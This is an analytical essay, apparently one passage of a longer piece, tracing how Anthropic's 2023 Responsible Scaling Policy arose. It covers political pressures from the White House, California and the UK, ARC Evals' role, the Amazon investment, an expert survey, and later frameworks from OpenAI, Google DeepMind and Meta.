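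Critics remembered the pause promise very differently. One of them, evidently Habryka, recalled asking Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push AI forward. More than a dozen times, he said, they told him that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. They compared the policy to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another critic described such assurances as routine.

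Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise, and he wished the first version had not given that impression so strongly. But he was surprised by how few specific examples critics had produced, and he could not remember hearing such assurances himself. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the complaint and called his comments consistent over time. Both recollections may be accurate, since Habryka was describing conversations with other employees.

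Hubinger evidently also answered his critics in 2026, maintaining that the old policy had clearly specified when Anthropic would pause and that the company had later changed those conditions. One critic replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky objected that changing it had taken a year of hard work. A difficult amendment process offers some protection, but Anthropic amended the policy before its promise had forced it to stop.

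### Evidence from 2023

Documents from 2023 partly support Karnofsky, showing that he did not invent the regulatory purpose afterwards. In autumn 2023 he wrote that the policies could build broad agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and that such agreement would make good regulation easier to get. ARC Evals had included an exception for dangerous competitors in its proposal from the start.

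His account is less reliable about Anthropic's intentions, because he did not work there when it wrote the policy. He asked readers to treat the account as his own thinking, not METR's or anyone else's. He also wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The closest provision in the 2023 policy is the emergency exception, which required a far worse situation than rivals lacking similar policies.

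The people closer to the drafting treated a pause as a real possibility. Anthropic promised one in the text and committed to preparing for it financially. Hubinger, who had helped to write the policy, used the word "pauses" in the title of his post. Christiano counted a higher chance of a pause among the benefits. Amodei was more guarded. In a podcast interview on 6 October 2023, less than three weeks after publication, he said that an indefinite or fixed halt to AI development "doesn't make much sense to me". According to a comment under Hubinger's post, he also said that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". He evidently expected that it might slow Anthropic down at some point, but he presented it as a way to avoid unnecessary delay.

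Anthropic abandoned the promise in 2026, but it may still have been sincere in 2023, since people often make promises they mean to keep and later find them too hard to keep. Abandoning it does count against the strongest version of the prior-planning explanation, in which the founders had decided long before that they would stop if safety fell behind, whatever others did. If they had been that firmly committed, Anthropic would probably have tried harder to keep some form of the promise that did not depend on its competitors.

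Karnofsky also mentioned that RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak, a few months after leading scientists had begun to warn publicly about catastrophe and shortly before the British summit. Anyone who extrapolated from that year would have expected far more government action by 2026 than followed. If Anthropic's leaders shared that expectation, they could promise in good faith to pause, assuming that the law would soon hold their competitors to similar rules.

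## The politics of 2023 and how other companies responded

In 2023 Amodei attended a meeting at the White House, testified to the US Senate and addressed ministers at a British summit. Anthropic published the RSP eight weeks after the Senate hearing and six weeks before the summit. If officials prompted the policy, they would probably have asked for something like it, or at least hinted that they wanted it, early enough for Anthropic to write it.

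### The political calendar

| Date in 2023 | Political event | Where the policy stood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The heads of four AI companies meet the US president and vice president. | Anthropic had announced its plan for commitments eight weeks earlier. |
| 30 May | Leaders of AI companies sign a statement about the risk of extinction. | Drafting may have begun. |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. | Drafting was under way. |
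| 25 July | Amodei testifies to a Senate subcommittee. | Drafting was under way. |
| 4 September | Britain opens formal talks with AI companies before its summit. | Anthropic was about two weeks from publication. |
| 5 October | Anthropic answers the British government's questions about safety. | The policy was 16 days old. |
| 1 November | The British summit opens. | The policy was 43 days old. |

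The White House does not seem to have asked for a written policy at its May meeting with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived White House announcement, gives the meeting's purpose as underscoring the companies' responsibility and the importance of safeguards. The companies then requested a second meeting, on cybersecurity, which the White House held. Security takes up a large part of the RSP, so the second meeting may have influenced it, but Amodei had already said in March 2022 that every AI company should keep bad actors from stealing its models.

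The extinction statement required even less of Anthropic, because signing it committed nobody to do anything. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement may have made the RSP easier to publish, since a company that wrote rules about thousands of deaths no longer looked eccentric. Anthropic's competitors had the same advantage, but they didn't publish similar policies that summer.

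The July commitments were more substantial. Anthropic and six other companies promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content
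- publish their systems' abilities and limits
- study AI's harms to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A company could keep all eight promises without ever pausing. The White House announcement committed companies to testing for dangers before release, but it didn't specify what results should delay a release, and it put no limit on training. Anthropic therefore can't have taken the central rule of its policy from these commitments.

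The companies agreed with the White House that independent experts would do part of the testing, which went further than Anthropic's RSP. The RSP required red-teaming by world-class experts at ASL-3 but did not specify that they had to come from outside the company. Anthropic did promise in the RSP to keep its White House commitments, so it had not withdrawn its agreement to independent testing.

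At the Senate hearing four days later, Amodei asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain and to have the most powerful systems tested, with government funding for the testing, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. He had probably been working on Anthropic's policy for about six weeks by then, but preparing his testimony may have sharpened his ideas about how the company should test its own models.

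The next day, the four companies from the May meeting announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety and best practices (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). So Anthropic was working on shared standards with its competitors while it wrote rules for itself. The announcement, like the White House commitments, shows that the whole industry wanted to look responsible that July, but it does not explain why only Anthropic made a promise to stop.

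### Traces of politics in the policy

Anthropic linked to the White House announcement five times in the RSP. All five links concern ASL-2, the level for models that it was already selling:

- It described the ASL-2 measures as ones "many of which we have previously committed to".
- In its summary of the levels, it noted that the ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped with the White House commitments.
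- It would treat model weights as "core intellectual property", in keeping with its promises earlier that year.
- It mentioned the overlap again after listing the deployment measures in full.
- It called its ASL-2 security measures "a superset of our recent voluntary commitments".

The phrase about intellectual property is the clearest borrowing. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, uses the same words for one of the July promises.

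Anthropic made no such link for the ASL-3 capability thresholds, the testing schedule or the promise to pause. The White House commitments influenced the part of the policy that describes existing good practice. Without them, Anthropic would have had to justify its ASL-2 measures in some other way, but the rest of the policy would read much the same.

Anthropic's credit to "emerging government policy proposals" is harder to interpret because it did not name them. The British government had published a white paper in March 2023 with five principles for regulating AI. The European Commission's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk. The White House was preparing an executive order. All three shared the RSP's general aim of matching precautions to danger, but none was known for requiring a developer to stop training when a test gave a certain result.

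Anthropic had good reason to thank governments if it hoped to influence them. Its credit to ARC Evals is more informative, because the company went on to thank the team for "substantial advice and collaboration" and named it again in the sections on testing.

### Where politicians got "responsible scaling"

Two governments were using the language of responsible scaling by September 2023. The evidence suggests that they and Anthropic both got the idea from ARC. If Anthropic had taken it from the governments, that would strongly support the explanation that its policy was a response to politics.

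The Californian case is the better documented. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, announced a bill, SB 294, that would require AI laboratories to "practice responsible scaling". TIME reported on it on 13 September, six days before the RSP. Companies that used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model would have to disclose:

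- which safety risks they tested for, and how they planned to improve the tests
- what they would do if they saw warning signs
- under what conditions they thought it would be dangerous to give their models unpredictable new abilities.

A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits. Companies would also be liable for harm if they failed to take proper precautions.

This is very close to a legal requirement to have an RSP. But SB 294 was an intent bill, a draft that California legislators introduce to attract comments and can't pass in that form, so no developer had to obey it. Wiener expected to fill in the details over the following months. Anthropic could hardly have written its policy in the six days after TIME's report.

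Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on the bill and quoted Christiano in support of it. Christiano said that laboratories could remove most of the risk if they had "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities" and reacted appropriately. ARC had advertised for someone to work on such commitments in 2022, more than a year before Wiener's announcement. The most likely reason for the bill's similarities to the RSP is that Christiano advised on both.

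Christiano was also one of seven advisers to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100 million to study the most advanced models, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The others included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Ministers gave Parliament the update on 19 September, the day Anthropic published its policy and named Christiano as one of its trustees.

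One man was advising Anthropic, a Californian senator and the British government on AI safety within the same few weeks. No public document shows that he gave Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, the phrase "responsible scaling", and others, including Anthropic's policy staff, could have done so. But ARC Evals did not credit any politician with the wording of its proposal.

Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's policy was a response to politics. The phrase appeared in a senator's press release before it appeared in the policy, but that order alone doesn't show that Anthropic copied the senator. Governments may still have affected how ARC presented its idea. The name "responsible scaling" suits ministers who want both safety and economic growth, though it suits AI companies just as well.

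### Britain's request and Anthropic's reply

Britain came closest to asking for an RSP. It opened formal talks with companies and other governments on 4 September, and one of its five objectives for the summit was to discuss what individual organisations should do to make advanced AI safer. Anthropic therefore knew at least two weeks before publishing the RSP that it would soon have to explain its safety measures.

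Donelan also asked companies to outline their safety policies in the nine areas listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six correspond to promises the companies had made at the White House, such as protecting model weights and marking AI-generated material. Britain added the prevention of misuse, controls on training data and "responsible capability scaling", which comes first on the list.

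The government said only that it made the request in September. If the request reached Anthropic after the 19th, it had no effect on the first version of the RSP. If it came earlier, Anthropic had at most 18 days' notice, too little to develop from scratch a policy that took its leaders three months. But that was enough time to decide to publish a nearly finished document before answering a minister. This is the most plausible way politics could have affected the release date.

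Anthropic answered the government in a letter of 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. In the letter, Anthropic welcomed Britain's advocacy and said that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Immediately after that, it wrote the ambiguous words "This motivated the publication".

If "this" refers to Britain's advocacy, the advocacy must have reached Anthropic before 19 September, but there is little public sign of it that early. Ministers described their whole AI programme to Parliament that day and didn't mention responsible scaling. Donelan had talked about it by 26 September, when ARC Evals cited one of her speeches and some of her tweets. She may also have discussed it privately with companies.

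Anthropic was also explaining only why it had published the policy. Companies usually keep their own rules internal, but a company that wants competitors to adopt similar rules has to let them see its own. This reading fits the rest of the answer, in which Anthropic hoped that adoption by other laboratories would start a "race to the top". Even if British encouragement led Anthropic to publish the policy, it may not have led Anthropic to write it.

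In the same answer, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. It argued that the pause rule gave it a commercial reason to do safety work, because it would have to solve the safety problems before it could scale further. That argument would appeal more to another AI company than to a government, which mostly needs to know that the developer will stop. A rival company would need to believe that a pause would be temporary and that it could act to end it.

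In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government announced on 27 October that the companies' answers were public. Its own guide to good practice, published the same day, described responsible capability scaling, under which a company would set out in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause. The government described this as a new framework that several companies were already using. Anthropic's policy was by then more than five weeks old, so at least one company had already done what the government described.

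Donelan continued to promote the idea after the summit. She told the House of Commons that she often called it "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). At the summit itself, however, some countries and companies agreed on 2 November that governments should lead the testing of new models before release, according to the chair's statement (UK Government, 2023). Under the RSP, Anthropic did its own testing, so if it wrote the policy mainly to satisfy the British government, it misjudged what the government most wanted from the summit.

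### A prototype for regulation

At the summit Amodei explained what he meant by calling such policies a prototype for regulation. Companies would try out their own versions and improve on one another's, and governments could then use the best parts to build "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". He did not want governments to copy the RSP into law, because it was a first attempt at a hard problem and almost certainly had flaws.

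ARC Evals had described the same process in more detail. It thought voluntary policies could be in place quickly and would provide "a testbed" for later rules, according to METR. It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned how to run the tests and keep their protections up to date. Regulators would eventually have working practices to start from and experienced people to hire. ARC Evals did not expect governments simply to adopt the companies' rules, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

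In its 2026 account, Anthropic says it had hoped that RSPs would become voluntary industry standards "or go on to inform AI laws", and it considers this a partial success. California, New York and the EU have started to require developers of advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. As Anthropic describes them, these laws require the part of the 2023 policy that was easiest to follow, since a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop.

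The aim of prototyping regulation fits the explanation that the policy came from earlier planning. Amodei had expressed a similar view in March 2022, and Barnes had done so early in 2023, both before politicians took much interest.

It fits the political-response explanation too, because a prototype for regulation is most useful when governments intend to regulate. Few legislators outside the EU were working on rules for advanced AI in March 2022. By the summer of 2023, the US Senate was holding hearings, California was preparing a bill and Britain had called a summit. People who had always meant to show governments how to regulate AI would naturally hurry at that point.

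A less flattering explanation is that a company expecting regulation gains by writing the first draft, because a law modelled on its own practice will be easy for it to follow and may be harder for its competitors. The company may also hope that a respectable voluntary policy will persuade legislators to leave the industry alone. Ofer, the reader who had challenged Karnofsky in February 2023, feared something similar. Amodei's statement that RSPs were no substitute for regulation counts against a motive of avoiding regulation, but it is compatible with a motive of shaping it.

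Public documents can't show which of these motives mattered most, since any of them would lead a company to publish a policy and recommend it to governments. An internal draft from before May 2023 would help, as would a message from someone at Anthropic explaining why September was the right month, but neither is public.

### Amazon's investment

On 25 September 2023, six days after the RSP came out, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Such a deal takes more than a week to negotiate, so the talks must have overlapped with the drafting, and Anthropic probably knew the announcement was close when it published the policy.

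Anthropic had good reasons to publish the policy first. An investor who learned of the promise to pause only after buying a stake could fairly complain. Employees and early supporters who feared a race would want some assurance before learning that Anthropic was taking billions of dollars from one of the world's largest technology companies.

Parts of the policy are relevant to a partner like Amazon, which sells computing services and had said in April that it would offer Claude to its customers. Anthropic promised to check its contracts with "distribution partners" against the safety levels, and every contract had to require the partner to follow the same or similar safety measures. At ASL-3, customers could keep the required records in their own cloud accounts. If Anthropic paused, its partners would keep the models they already had.

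That last clause would reassure a cloud company, but nothing in the text applies to Amazon alone, and Anthropic would have needed such rules for any business that resold its models. Amazon also doesn't seem to have been especially keen on policies like this, since it did not publish its own until February 2025.

Anthropic made a potentially expensive promise six days before announcing a large investment from Amazon, and Amazon went ahead anyway. The timing doesn't establish whether the deal determined the RSP's date, whether the policy helped secure the deal, or whether both just happened to be ready in the same month. It does weaken any argument that relies on the date alone, such as one linking the RSP to the summit six weeks later.

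### What experts already supported

Anthropic didn't need a minister or an investor to tell it that dangerous-capability tests were a good idea, because nearly everyone in the field agreed. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 92 experts a list of 50 things that companies trying to build AGI might do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, including 25 who worked at such companies. The following shares agreed, somewhat or strongly, with six of the proposals closest to the RSP:

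| Proposal | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities. | 98% |
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. | 98% |
| Pause development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. | 92% |
| Raise security in step with capability, until it matches that of intelligence agencies. | 88% |
| Increase the computation used in the largest training runs only gradually. | 80% |
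| Don't deploy models much more capable than any that exist. | 57% |

People at the companies were less enthusiastic about pausing. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.36, compared with 1.91 for academics and 1.91 for people at nonprofits and think tanks. With so few respondents, the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect, since the companies would bear the cost of a pause.

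These figures probably overstate how much the experts agreed. Schuett and colleagues kept the statements abstract and suspected that this had raised the scores. They did not define "sufficiently dangerous" or say when companies should start doing these things. Someone who expected dangerous models next year and someone who expected them in 2060 could both agree to the pause.

The researchers chose respondents they regarded as leading experts and acknowledged a bias towards people they knew. The 33 who agreed to be named included Karnofsky, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, who became an Anthropic trustee that September. The survey therefore partly reflects the views of people close to ARC and Anthropic.

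Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether a company should announce in advance which abilities would make it stop. They invited respondents to suggest practices missing from the list and received 50 more. These included setting out "red lines" in advance, and testing during training and being prepared to stop a run that looked dangerous, each suggested by a single person. The researchers wrote that it was still unclear what a company should do after finding a dangerous ability, and noted that ARC was already developing a standard for AI companies.

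By May 2023, it was common for people who worked on AI safety to support a pause in principle, as the founders did. It was still rare to turn that principle into published thresholds with a consequence for each. ARC and Anthropic were doing that work, while most experts, at least in their answers to this survey, had only endorsed the principle.

### How other companies compare

Anthropic's competitors faced much the same political pressure. In October, the British government listed answers from the same seven companies that had made commitments at the White House in July. Anthropic was the only one of them that had by then published a policy with thresholds at which it would stop scaling.

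| Company and policy | Published | Time after the RSP | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | OpenAI grades each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It may release a model only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and may develop it further only if they bring the risk down to high. |
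| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | The company defines "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. When early tests suggest that a model is close to one, it draws up a plan for safeguards. |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 16 months | Meta looks at hacking and at chemical and biological weapons. It will not release a high-risk model, and will stop developing a critical-risk one, unless it can reduce the danger. |

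These policies differ in strictness as well as date. OpenAI promised to run its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic required tests after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. The first version of Google DeepMind's policy also listed several security levels without tying them to particular capabilities, so readers could not tell which protections a dangerous model would need.

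Other companies under the same political pressure did not publish similar documents at about the same time, which suggests that politics alone did not produce the RSP and that something particular to Anthropic also mattered. Its founders' beliefs are an obvious candidate, but Anthropic differed from the other companies in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of those beliefs.

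Anthropic's ties to ARC Evals are the most important. OpenAI had some exposure to the idea because ARC also tested its models, but it had no equivalent of Amodei's conversation with Christiano about how to limit scaling. The founders formed and maintained Anthropic's ties to ARC, so these can't be entirely separated from the founders' influence, but a different group of founders with the same access to Christiano might have done much the same.

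Google's size probably also made it slower than Anthropic to publish promises about its models, although it helped Google protect them. Anthropic was small, its leaders agreed about AI risk, and its chief executive could write drafts himself and take them to a sympathetic board. Google DeepMind belonged to one of the largest companies in the world, where a promise to stop training a model could affect many products and would need approval from many more people.

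The delay at Google DeepMind does not mean that its staff cared less about risk. Eleven of the 33 named respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey worked there, compared with one from Anthropic. The named respondents chose to be listed, so they aren't a fair sample of their employers' staff, and another 18 stayed anonymous. But Google DeepMind clearly had researchers who supported tests and pauses in the spring of 2023, and it still took another year to publish a policy. Concern among staff was not enough to get one out quickly, though concern among the company's leaders may have been.

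OpenAI is the best comparison because it was also a young company in San Francisco, with staff who worried about catastrophe and a written promise to stop competing in some circumstances. In October 2023 it announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks and said it was working on a "risk-informed development policy". In November its board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, but OpenAI still finished the policy only three months after Anthropic finished its own, about as long as Anthropic had spent on drafting.

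OpenAI, the company most like Anthropic, therefore had the shortest delay. This suggests that much of Anthropic's lead came from features it shared with OpenAI but not with Google or Meta, and that its founders' particular convictions account for a few months of the lead at most. A supporter of the prior-planning explanation could answer that OpenAI resembled Anthropic partly because Anthropic's founders had helped shape OpenAI.

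Imitation makes these intervals harder to interpret. OpenAI's framework distinguishes "containment measures", for the risks of possessing a model, from measures for the risks of its "active use". Anthropic had drawn the same distinction in almost the same words three months earlier. Given the order of publication, OpenAI probably borrowed it, though both companies may have taken it from a shared source. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used effective compute as a unit in their policies after Anthropic had.

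Companies that copied from the RSP didn't have to solve every problem again, so it probably let them publish sooner. The three months between Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's therefore understate Anthropic's influence, because without the RSP, OpenAI might have published much later or written a different kind of document. Once Anthropic had published, journalists and employees could also ask every other company where its policy was, a question Anthropic hadn't faced because it published first.

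Later safety frameworks written at governments' request tended to come out close to an AI summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. In Seoul, companies including Meta promised governments they would publish frameworks with risk thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month. In September 2023, by contrast, Britain had asked seven companies only to outline their existing safety policies, and six of them answered without publishing anything like the RSP.
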